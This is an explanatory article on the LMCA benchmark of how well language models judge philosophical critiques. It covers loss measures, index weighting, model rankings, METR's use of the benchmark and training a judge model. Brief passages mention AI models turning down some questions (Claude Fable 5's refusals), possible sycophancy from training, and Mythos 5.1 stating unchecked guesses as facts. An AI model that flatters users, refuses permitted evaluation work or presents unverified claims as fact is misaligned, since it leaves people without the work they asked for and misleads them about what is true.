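Claude Opus 4's rating of the failed attack on Aunt Dahlia's first premise was one of the model's largest mistakes. Here are the ratings that enter the formula:

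| | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total loss is 0.73. It would be 0.71 against Oesterheld's ratings and 0.685 against Nguyen's, because they gave the critique slightly more credit. The model agreed with all three people that the critique was clear, had no dead weight and made a single point. Getting those three ratings right meant the loss could not have been higher than 0.8.

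The ranking error might not detect this mistake. Cooper gave the good critique of the same argument an overall rating of 1. If a model rated the good critique 0.95 and the bad one 0.9, it would order the pair correctly and have no ranking error, although it had accepted a critique that three experts thought worthless. Absolute ratings therefore matter if a model is to judge a single new critique, because researchers need to know whether an expert would give that critique a similar rating.

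The switch at a clarity of 0.5 makes the loss jump. Suppose a model gives a critique a clarity of 0.9 and an overall rating of 0.3, while the human gives it an overall rating of 0.2, and the two agree on everything else. If the human's clarity rating is 0.50, the loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.09. If it's 0.49, the loss is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.255. The loss nearly triples because of a 0.01 difference in clarity, which is too small for any rater to justify. Since 0.5 is the rubric's rating for a fairly vague critique, some ratings will probably fall near the threshold. Changing the weights gradually would avoid the problem.

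Only the human's clarity rating determines which formula the loss uses. When the draft compares two people with this measure, the result can therefore depend slightly on whose ratings are the reference. For example, if one person gives a clarity of 0.4 and the other 0.9, swapping their roles changes the formula.

Absolute differences don't reward hedging the way squared ones do. The model that was right 80 per cent of the time about perfect and worthless critiques has a mean absolute error of 0.2 if it answers 1 or 0, but 0.302 if it answers 0.83 or 0.17. The custom loss still depends on prior guesses, and it can still favour a model that doesn't distinguish good critiques from bad ones. In the example with one good critique and nine bad ones, a judge that gives all ten 0.05 has a mean absolute error of 0.105. A judge that identifies the good critique, giving it 0.9 and the bad ones 0.2,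 has a worse error of 0.135 because it rates the nine bad ones a little too high.

Another complication is that a model may not finish its answer, as happened in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. The study calculated the custom loss on the 747 critiques in its copy that had complete human ratings, and left out any response without seven valid numbers. It allowed each response 1,024 tokens. Gemma models almost always finished within that limit, but most responses from Qwen3.8-27B reached it in the middle of their reasoning. Scoring only the finished responses would have tested Qwen on the critiques it could rate quickly, which may have been the easy ones. The researchers therefore ran Qwen again on 324 critiques with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and kept those scores separate from the others.

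### Correlation with the experts' average

The LMCA score that Epoch AI publishes is based on the Pearson correlation with the experts' average overall ratings. If a critique has only one human rating, that rating serves as the average. The formula is:

r = Σ(m − mean of m)(h − mean of h) / √(Σ(m − mean of m)² × Σ(h − mean of h)²)

where Σ means the sum over all the critiques. In the example, the expert's ratings differ from their average by 0.433, −0.167 and −0.267. Model X's differ from its own average by 0.05, −0.05 and 0. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives 0.03. The squared differences add up to 0.287 for the expert and 0.005 for the model, so r = 0.03 / √(0.287 × 0.005) = 0.79. As an LMCA score, this would be 79.

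Adding 0.2 to all of a model's ratings doesn't change the correlation, and neither does halving them. So Model X isn't penalised for rating all three critiques between 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation is undefined for the constant guess, because its ratings don't vary and the formula would divide by zero.

This handles the simplest calibration problems but keeps some information about how much better one critique is than another, so Model Y scores lower than Model X even though it has the order right. The expert rated the middle critique nearly as low as the worst, but Model Y rated it nearly as high as the best, and shifting or stretching Model Y's ratings can't fix that. Whether this is a worse mistake than Model X's depends on how the ratings are used. Either model would do for finding the best critique, but both would mislead someone who wants every critique above 0.5.

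Correlation removes only the overrating that affects all critiques in the same way. Before training, the model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave very weak critiques an average rating of 0.62 if people had written them and 0.72 if language models had. The extra 0.1 for model-written critiques lowers the model's correlation because it's unrelated to how good they are.

The published score also compares critiques of different positions, which the ranking errors do not. Suppose an expert rates two critiques of position P at 0.8 and 0.6, and two critiques of position Q at 0.3 and 0.1. A model rates the critiques of P at 0.6 and 0.8, and those of Q at 0.1 and 0.3. It puts both pairs in the wrong order, so its pairwise ranking error is 1, the worst possible. But its ratings have a correlation of 0.72 with the expert's, because it also rates both critiques of P above both critiques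 of Q.

Some of that knowledge is useful, since a good judge should be able to tell that one position has a fatal flaw and another has only been nitpicked. But a model could get such comparisons right without following any single critique closely, if it had a rough idea of which topics attract good objections or which positions came with critiques by the LMCA team. The expert's own ratings may also be less comparable across positions than within one.

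Comparing across positions has the advantage of using every critique, even if it's the only one for its position. A correlation over all 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version should be less noisy than an average over positions that often have just two or three. Researchers could get some of the benefits of both methods by also reporting a second correlation, calculated after subtracting each position's average from its ratings. In the example with P and Q, this second correlation would be −1.

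### How the measure changes the ranking of models

The draft's two measures disagree about some real models. In this table, the figures after ± are the margins of error, and lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 ± 0.018 | 0.375 ± 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.318 ± 0.013 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 ± 0.021 | 0.312 ± 0.010 |
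| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 ± 0.025 | 0.358 ± 0.015 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest ranking error of the four but the highest custom loss. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash is worse at ordering critiques, but its ratings are clearly closer to the experts' ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite has a ranking error of 0.173, which is no better than random ratings, yet its custom loss is slightly lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error overlap.

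Poor calibration is the most likely explanation. If Gemini 2.5 Flash rates critiques too highly, or gives too many ratings near 0 and 1, its custom loss will be high even when it rates the better critique higher. The draft doesn't give the models' average ratings, which would help to settle this. The difference in ordering between the two Flash models is also less certain than the difference in custom loss, since the margins of error overlap for ordering but not for custom loss.

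Part of the reversal, however, could come from differences in the prompts or the critiques. For the ranking results, the models had to give only an overall rating, while the custom loss requires all seven ratings, so the prompts must have been different. The ranking error used 856 pairs of critiques, while the custom loss used 933 single critiques, including those that were the only one for their position. Someone with the data could isolate the effect of the measure by calculating both scores from the same set of answers.

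The choice of measure makes less difference to the ranking of the top models. GPT-5 came first on both, and o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.1 took the next two places in one order or the other.

### How the Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the benchmarks

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) combines the LMCA score with scores on ACCoRD and on the DTBench capability questions. Cooper and colleagues calculate it as:

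CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

The index runs from 0, which corresponds to random guessing, to 100. LMCA fits this scale without any adjustment, since random ratings have an expected correlation of 0 with the experts'. DTBench doesn't, because random guessing gets 40 per cent of its questions right, as Epoch AI reports. Without an adjustment, a model that knew nothing would get 0.2 × 40 = 8 points on the index. The natural correction is:

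adjusted score = 100 × (accuracy − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40)

This turns 40 per cent into 0 and 100 per cent into 100. A model with 70 per cent of the answers right would get 50, and one with 98 per cent would get about 97. ACCoRD also needs a correction, since random answers pass some of its checks. For example, if a model picked two probabilities at random, the probability of A would be at least as high as that of "A and B" half the time.

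A perfect model wouldn't score 100 on the index, because noise in the human ratings limits the best possible LMCA score to an estimated 85. Cooper and colleagues expect someone who answered every DTBench question correctly to score 100 or very close to it, and a perfectly consistent model scores 100 on ACCoRD. The ceiling for the index is therefore:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91

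Any error in the LMCA ceiling shifts the index's ceiling by 60 per cent as much. If the LMCA ceiling were really 75, the index's ceiling would be 85. The highest score in August 2026, Claude Opus 5's 73.6, would then be about 11 points below the ceiling instead of 17.

A point means something different on each benchmark. An LMCA score of 70 is a correlation of 0.7, so a straight-line prediction from the model's ratings would account for 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the variation in the experts' ratings. With the correction above, a DTBench score of 70 means that the model got 82 per cent of the questions right. There's no principled way to convert one into the other, so the weights are a judgement about what matters. They make LMCA the main component, but a model can still make up for poor judgement of arguments with higher scores on the other benchmarks. A model with 60 on LMCA, 80 on ACCoRD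 and 97 on DTBench would get 71.4 overall, slightly more than the 71 it would get with 70, 60 and 85.

Refusals also affect the index. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Claude Opus 5's answers for those, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Counting refusals as wrong would have made the score depend on willingness to answer as well as reasoning, and leaving those questions out of Fable 5's score would have meant comparing it with the other models on a different set of questions.

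The team plans to add new benchmarks, retire those on which models have reached the ceiling, and perhaps change the weights. DTBench is the obvious candidate for retirement. If the team dropped DTBench and kept the other two in the same proportions, LMCA would count for 75 per cent and ACCoRD for 25 per cent. The index's ceiling would fall to about 89, and the model with scores of 60, 80 and 97 would drop from 71.4 to 65 with the same answers. Scores will therefore be comparable over time only if the team recalculates older models' scores whenever it changes the index.

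## How language models have scored

To test a model on LMCA, researchers give it a position, a critique of that position and instructions for rating the critique. They also choose how the model should reason, for how long and how many times it should try, and these choices can change its score.

### Running the test

For the 2025 ranking, Cooper and colleagues used a short prompt containing the two texts and a description of the overall scale. It asks the model to think step by step and then give one number between 0 and 1 in a format that a program can read. The order matters because a model writes one token at a time, so reasoning written after the number could not change it. The prompt includes no examples of rated critiques, so the model has to work out how strict to be from the description alone.

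Models normally sample each token from the probabilities they calculate, so the same model can give the same critique different ratings on different runs. Researchers can average several runs to reduce this noise, or use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding makes a result easy to repeat, but an error in the rating can't be averaged out across runs.

For the 2026 scores, Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum token limit and maximum effort level, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to Epoch AI, they kept each developer's default settings for the random choice of tokens. A model run at a lower effort level might get worse ratings than its published score suggests.

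### What a short token limit can do

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, the September 2026 study that used LMCA as a side test, shows why the token limit matters. The researchers wrote descriptions of an agent that is cautious with its own money and other resources, and trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to behave as if they were always given such a description. To check whether this training damaged other abilities, they also had the models rate critiques.

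A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off most of Qwen3.8-27B's answers. Leaving those answers out of the average, as the study's rule required, can distort a score. Suppose a model rates 60 of 100 critiques within the limit, with an average loss of 0.20. The other 40 are harder, and its average loss on them would be 0.40 if it had room to finish. Its average over all 100 would be 0.28, but its reported score is 0.20.

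Now suppose training shortens the model's answers without changing any of its ratings. The model would then finish all 100 critiques and score 0.28, so training would seem to have made it a much worse judge.

The researchers avoided this by rerunning Qwen with a higher limit. On the multiple-choice tests in the same study, they counted an unreadable answer as wrong. LMCA has no equivalent, because a rating can be more or less wrong. A scorer could fill in each missing answer with the average human rating, which would at least keep the set of critiques the same for every model.

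The study is also unclear about whether the models' thinking mode was on. Its appendix lists LMCA as the only test that used it in one place and DTBench in another. Thinking uses tokens, so this affects how restrictive the 1,024-token limit was.

The limit hardly affected Gemma. These are its custom weighted losses, where lower is better:

| | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.355 | 0.318 |
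| Twelve versions trained to be cautious | 0.341 to 0.357 | 0.310 to 0.324 |
| Version trained on an unrelated character | 0.378 | 0.347 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.017, so training for caution made no measurable difference. The researchers included the unrelated character, the keeper of a small town's mineral collection, to separate the effects of caution from the effects of training on any character. The version trained on this character was the only one whose loss was outside the original model's margin of error, and it was worse on both models. The researchers connect this with its training, which ended further from the behaviour it was supposed to copy.

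LMCA can therefore detect side effects of training that have nothing to do with philosophy. But the study used its own prompt, so its losses aren't comparable with the draft's.

### The 2025 ranking

It wasn't obvious that generally better models would be better at judging philosophical arguments. Models learn from text that contains both good and bad philosophy, and Cooper and colleagues point out that later training could make the models' judgement worse. A model trained hard to please its users may become sycophantic, giving answers that they want to hear. Safety training might make a model less likely to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers often have to do.

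The draft ranked 42 models by weighted pairwise ranking error against Emery Cooper's ratings, over 255 positions and 856 pairs of critiques. Here are the results for some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models:

| Model | Version date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |
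| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.099 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.090 |
| Random ratings | | 0.173 |

Random ratings produce an average error equal to half the average gap between the human ratings. GPT-5's error was 46 per cent of that produced by random ratings. If each pair is weighted by the gap between its human ratings, GPT-5 ordered about 77 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

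Newer and larger models generally did better, and their order roughly matched other rankings of general ability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.111, scored slightly worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, only equalled GPT-4 from January 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random.

This is good evidence that sycophancy and safety training weren't cancelling out the progress in general ability. They could still have made every model somewhat less accurate. To find out, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with and without that training.

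The order of the top models is also uncertain. GPT-5's margin of error was 0.016, and the margins of the next nine models all overlap with its own. Because every model rated the same pairs, comparing them pair by pair might separate some of them. The custom weighted loss, which uses more of the data, does separate a few. For example, GPT-5 scored 0.211 ± 0.009 on it and o3-pro scored 0.234 ± 0.009, although the two had nearly the same ranking error.

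The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was gpt-oss-120b, with a score of 0.131. The team ran compressed versions of this model and several others, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Compression can reduce accuracy, so the full versions may be slightly better than the ranking suggests.

### How Claude Opus 4 accepted a bad objection

Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest mistakes when it gave an overall rating of 0.9 to the failed attack on Aunt Dahlia's first premise. Three experts rated the attack between 0 and 0.05. The premise reports that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the critic wrongly objects that it already contains an "ought".

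The model's written reasoning came close to the right answer. It described the premise as a statement of what someone believes and labeled it "grammatically descriptive". But it then treated the premise as one that "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and labeled this a well-known fallacy. It did not mention that someone who rejects all moral obligations could still accept the premise.

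This mistake affected several of the ratings. Because the model accepted the objection, it also rated the objection highly for strength and correctness, and praised it as insightful and free of errors. Only a few sentences of the answer are about whether the objection works. The rest follow from the model's conclusion that it does, although the answer looks thorough because it has a paragraph on each of the seven ratings.

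Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. They found that few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes worked examples, could get models to reason much more thoroughly and avoid some but not all of these failures. They don't report in the draft how much this improved the models' scores.

### Thinking made little difference

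If models fail because they don't think enough, we would expect reasoning models to do much better. In 2025 they didn't. The draft compared ten pairs, each consisting of a model with and without "thinking", the long working that reasoning models are trained to write before they answer. In some pairs the team changed a setting, and in others it used two versions of the model. The figures are weighted pairwise ranking errors:

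| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

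Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, while the margins of error were around 0.02.

Cooper and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because they believe longer reasoning can produce better ratings. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the habits models learn there don't carry over to conceptual questions. A model can often catch a mistake in mathematics by substituting its answer back into the problem, but it has no similar routine for deciding whether a premise about someone's beliefs is normative.

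That may be right, but the comparison doesn't test it directly, because the prompt asked every model to think step by step. Even the models without trained thinking wrote out some reasoning. The results show that trained thinking added little to ordinary written reasoning on this task, but not whether a model would do as well if it gave a number straight away.

The ten pairs also include no OpenAI models, though OpenAI's reasoning models took the top two places in the ranking. Its reasoning model o3 had an error of 0.094, while GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, had an error of 0.127. The two versions are dated only two days apart. They may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking either, but it's a reason not to conclude that training models to reason didn't help them judge arguments.

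The 2026 scores all come from models at their maximum settings, so they can't show whether thinking helps now. Running one current model on the same critiques at several effort levels would help test this. If its score rose steadily with effort, that would be evidence against the idea that thinking doesn't carry over, at least for models trained since the draft.

### Scores in August 2026

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6 ± 2.1. The index combines LMCA with ACCoRD and DTBench, so this score only sets a lower limit on the model's LMCA score. Even if Opus 5 had perfect scores on the other two benchmarks, which would contribute 40 points to the index, its LMCA score would have to be at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56. If it had 80 on ACCoRD and 97 on DTBench, for example, its LMCA score would be about 64. Cooper and colleagues say only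 that the best LMCA score was still well below the estimated ceiling of 85.

We can't measure progress by subtracting the 2025 results from these scores, because the 2025 results are errors in ordering critiques of the same position, while the LMCA score is a correlation across all critiques. The dataset had also grown by half. To measure the trend, Cooper and colleagues used the index scores of models that were their company's most capable when released. These scores rose roughly linearly from late 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

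On the index, LMCA's ranking matched general ability less closely. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' top performers on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. This could mean that conceptual reasoning is partly a separate skill. Small differences could also come from noise, and Opus 5 supplied the answers to questions that Fable 5 refused.

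Extrapolating from past scores, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later, around August 2027. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it can hardly distinguish them. The researchers were very uncertain about when ACCoRD would saturate.

The estimate for LMCA depends on the ceiling as well as the trend. The ceiling of 85 is based on only about 50 critiques, so the true value could be several points higher or lower. If it's lower, the best models are closer to the limit and their scores should level off sooner. Someone who took 85 as exact might think that progress in conceptual reasoning had stalled, when noise in the human ratings was keeping scores from rising further.

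The index's trend will also be hard to sustain, because DTBench makes up a fifth of the index and the best models have almost no room left to improve on it. For the index to keep rising at the same rate, LMCA and ACCoRD scores will have to rise faster to make up for DTBench.

### METR's use of LMCA

METR, the independent evaluation group, used LMCA in a pre-release test of how far Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research and development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

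LMCA was a minor part of the evidence. METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also drew on its own earlier work on AI capabilities and on one source it couldn't disclose. To complement these, it had 10 business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran three tests:

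- Sunlight, in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a limited version of a competition to train a small language model quickly
- LMCA

Mythos 5.1 generally beat public models on these tests. It did especially well on the speedrun, where it was much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that its training had been optimised for similar tasks. But METR rated its performance "subexpert" on Sunlight and LMCA, the two tests that required the most judgement and open-ended reasoning.

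The system card doesn't give the LMCA score or METR's standard for expert level, so "subexpert" is hard to interpret. A single expert's ratings contain errors too, so a real expert would probably score below 85. If that standard was 85, a model could fall short and still match Cooper's ratings as well as another expert would. If METR instead compared the model with individual human raters, "subexpert" is a more serious finding.

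METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level in the skills that make up a researcher's judgement, such as foresight and creating one's own feedback. It therefore thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the model would speed researchers up noticeably. LMCA supports only part of this conclusion, because rating a finished objection takes judgement but doesn't involve planning a project or noticing halfway through that an experiment is going wrong.

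Sunlight and the Anthropic researcher METR interviewed support the same conclusion as LMCA. Anthropic reports from its daily use of Mythos 5.1 that the model often states easily checked guesses as facts and fails to verify important claims. Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake when it called the objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise correct without checking whether a moral sceptic could accept the premise.

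## Training judges on the ratings and grading new arguments

Researchers can also use LMCA's ratings to train a model to rate critiques as the experts do. Such a model could grade arguments no expert has read, and researchers could use its grades as feedback to train other models to argue better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* took the first step in August 2026 by fine-tuning a model (continuing its training) on the ratings, a small, specialised dataset.

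The researchers trained the model to rate critiques without any written reasoning, although models usually reason in writing first. There was little good written reasoning for the model to imitate, because LMCA's raters left few comments and writing out the full reasoning behind a rating takes an expert much more work than giving the rating.

### A rating from a single digit

They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with the short prompt from the LMCA draft. They changed the prompt to ask for a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers took the probabilities that the model gave to the ten digits, rescaled them to add up to 1 and calculated the average digit:

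expected digit = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 2, 0.3 to 3 and 0.2 to 7, the expected digit is 1 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 3.3. Dividing by 9 gives 0.37 on LMCA's scale. The calculation gives the same answer every time, so averaging several runs is unnecessary.

A small test compared this method with written reasoning. The figures are weighted pairwise ranking errors, where lower is better:

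| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

The researchers couldn't see Opus 4.8's token probabilities, so they turned off its extended thinking, asked it for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. Written reasoning lowered Qwen's error by 8 per cent and Opus's by 23 per cent. The results have no margins of error, and Qwen's difference could easily be noise, but Opus's result suggests that written reasoning helps a strong model judge arguments. The 2025 comparison of models with and without trained thinking couldn't test this.

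### Training towards a bell curve

The simplest way to train the model would be to adjust it until its expected digit matched the expert's rating, but this would equally reward very different sets of probabilities that have the same average. Suppose the expert's rating corresponds to a 3. A model that divides its probability evenly among 2, 3 and 4 has an expected digit of 3. So does a model that gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 9 a probability of 1/3, although it treats a mediocre critique as either worthless or perfect.

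The researchers instead set a target probability for each digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. The standard formula is:

target(k) ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2σ²)

In this formula, k is the digit, y is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve. If y is 3 and σ is 1, the targets are about 40 per cent for 3, 24 per cent each for 2 and 4, and 5 per cent each for 1 and 5. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ target(k) × log p(k), which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets. The model that puts nearly all its probability on 0 and 9 has a very large loss, because it gives almost none to 3.

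Making 3 the only correct answer would also prevent that kind of bet, but a 4 would then score no better than a 9. The bell curve penalises near misses much less. This suits LMCA because experts whose ratings differ slightly in the middle of the scale sometimes can't find a concrete reason for the difference.

The researchers kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional numbers used to adjust them. The weights form large grids, and the adapter changes a grid by adding the product of two much thinner ones, here 16 numbers wide. For a 5,000 by 5,000 grid, that means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

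### How much the judge improved

The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. For each split, they trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the training data. The trained model beat the original on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also used far less computation than the two Claude models, which reasoned in full and had three ratings averaged.

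A follow-up on the fourth split showed that three epochs weren't enough:

| Test error on the fourth split | Original model | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

In English, the error fell by 31 per cent after three epochs and by 52 per cent after twelve. The twelve-epoch model was trained on fewer critiques, 262 instead of 343, because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. Its test error was much lower than the three-epoch model's even though it fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, which often makes a model worse on new material. This is only one split, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

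The researchers conclude that models can judge conceptual arguments better than they do with a plain prompt. This is plausible, since a model can hardly learn philosophy from a few hundred ratings. But it could learn how Emery Cooper rates. The short prompt leaves out the rubric's rules on literal reading, ambiguity and points already taken into account, and a model might pick these up from her ratings and score better without getting any better at following an argument.

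The Claude models had no rated examples to learn from, so the remaining gap between Qwen and Opus is probably larger than measured. A fairer comparison would give Opus the full rubric and a few dozen rated critiques. The researchers could also look at critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated differently. If training moved Qwen's ratings towards Cooper's and away from Oesterheld's, some of the gain would come from learning Cooper's taste.

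### Reasoning or style

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, which were often model-written. On one split, the original model rated 29 per cent of the very weak model-written critiques and 10 per cent of the very weak human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. The trained model rated none of them that high.

This could mean that the model had learned to follow the reasoning. It could instead have learned to distrust anything that sounds like a chatbot, which would work fairly well on LMCA because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. The improvement on human-written critiques is only slight evidence against this second explanation, since 10 per cent of the 42 human-written critiques is about four.

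The drop to zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the training target makes very high ratings rarer for every critique. For a perfect critique, the bell curve is centred on 9, the highest digit, so the spread can only pull the average down. With a σ of 1, a model that matched the target exactly would have an expected digit of about 8.5, which is a rating of 0.94. With a σ of 1.5, the expected digit would be about 8.1, a rating just under 0.9, so even a perfect critique would miss the threshold. The ranking error is better evidence, because it doesn't improve when a model just gives everything lower ratings.

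To test whether the model relied on style, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. It kept its advantage over the original model. If it had only learned to spot phrases common in weak critiques, it should have lost most of that advantage.

The results in Mandarin were less consistent, and the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five splits. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, because twelve epochs brought the Mandarin error on the fourth split almost down to the English one. But three epochs had already improved the Mandarin ratings on that split, so longer training may not help on the two splits where the model got worse.

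These tests show that memorised English wording doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers acknowledge that the tests don't rule out cues that survive rewriting and translation. A rewritten critique may keep its length, the order of its points and the kind of objection it makes. A judge could pass both tests without checking whether a critique's examples work, if it had learned that long critiques with a worked example tend to be good and short complaints about missing nuance tend to be bad.

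Even before training, Qwen gave rewritten critiques nearly the same ratings as the originals, which also makes the rewriting test harder to interpret. If fluent, confident wording had been inflating its ratings, we would expect them to change once that style was removed. So either the rewrites were just as fluent and confident, which would make this a weak test of the style's effect, or Qwen was overrating weak critiques for some other reason.

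A better test would change a critique's reasoning but keep its style. For example, someone could edit the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to make the same accusation against premise 1 instead of premise 2, at the same length and in almost the same words. A judge that follows the argument should lower its rating from nearly 1 to nearly 0. An expert would only have to confirm that each edit ruined the critique, which should be quicker than rating a new one.

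Even a judge that passed this test might do worse on critiques unlike those in LMCA. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that its developers tuned on a small part of their data until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time, but it matched only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set. The Qwen judge improved on critiques it hadn't seen, but they came from the same collection as its training data. Critiques by newer models, or on topics that are rare in LMCA, would be a harder test.

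### Grading critiques that models write

LMCA can also help measure how well models write objections, not just how well they judge them. Cooper and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require fine-tuning. For example, if a position already has three rated critiques, Model A writes a fourth. Model B then rates it, using the rubric and the three existing critiques with their ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, though they give no figures. They hope to add a measure of how well models write critiques to the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which so far includes only how well models judge arguments. The team had already found its judges useful in late 2025, when it began developing prompts that help models write better critiques.

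The existing ratings show model B how strict the experts are and which objections they found convincing. In the Aunt Dahlia case, it would see that the experts rated an attack on premise 1 close to zero and an attack on premise 2 close to the maximum. If model A wrote another version of the successful attack, model B could rate it by comparing it with the original.

A new objection is harder to grade. Suppose model A objects that nobody is right about everything, so premise 2 must be false. This objection deserves a low rating, because the position depends only on whether an "ought" follows from descriptive premises, not on whether Aunt Dahlia is infallible. Neither rated critique makes that point, so model B has to work it out. Model B will often have little guidance, because many positions have few rated critiques.

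Researchers could check the method by hiding one expert-rated critique at a time and having model B rate it with the help of the others. They would also need experts to rate a sample of new critiques, since the best models may write ones more sophisticated than any in the dataset, or wrong in subtler ways.

Critiques are easier to grade when experts know what the mistakes are. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its errors, so a grader can check whether a critique identifies a real error. Philosophical positions have no complete list of flaws. The best critiques in LMCA form a partial list, but a judge that relied on it would undervalue good new objections.

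### Counterexamples to definitions

Evidence from outside the LMCA team suggests an untrained judge will be too generous. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose a definition, look for cases it gets wrong and repair it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and they repeated these steps.

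Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. On average they accepted 32 per cent as valid. Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60 per cent. With five human judgements of each counterexample, there are 300 comparisons, and the reported figures imply this breakdown:

| | Human accepted | Human rejected |
|---|---|---|
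| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

The human agreed with 90 per cent of Opus's rejections of counterexamples, but rejected 53 per cent of the counterexamples that Opus accepted. A researcher could therefore use such a judge to filter out bad objections, but its approval would be weak evidence that an objection is good.

One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus and all five people accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game without enjoying it. Another counterexample about games relied on children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said that make-believe like this isn't a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample, partly because developmental psychologists call such play a game. LMCA's rubric gives no credit for an appeal to authority like this.

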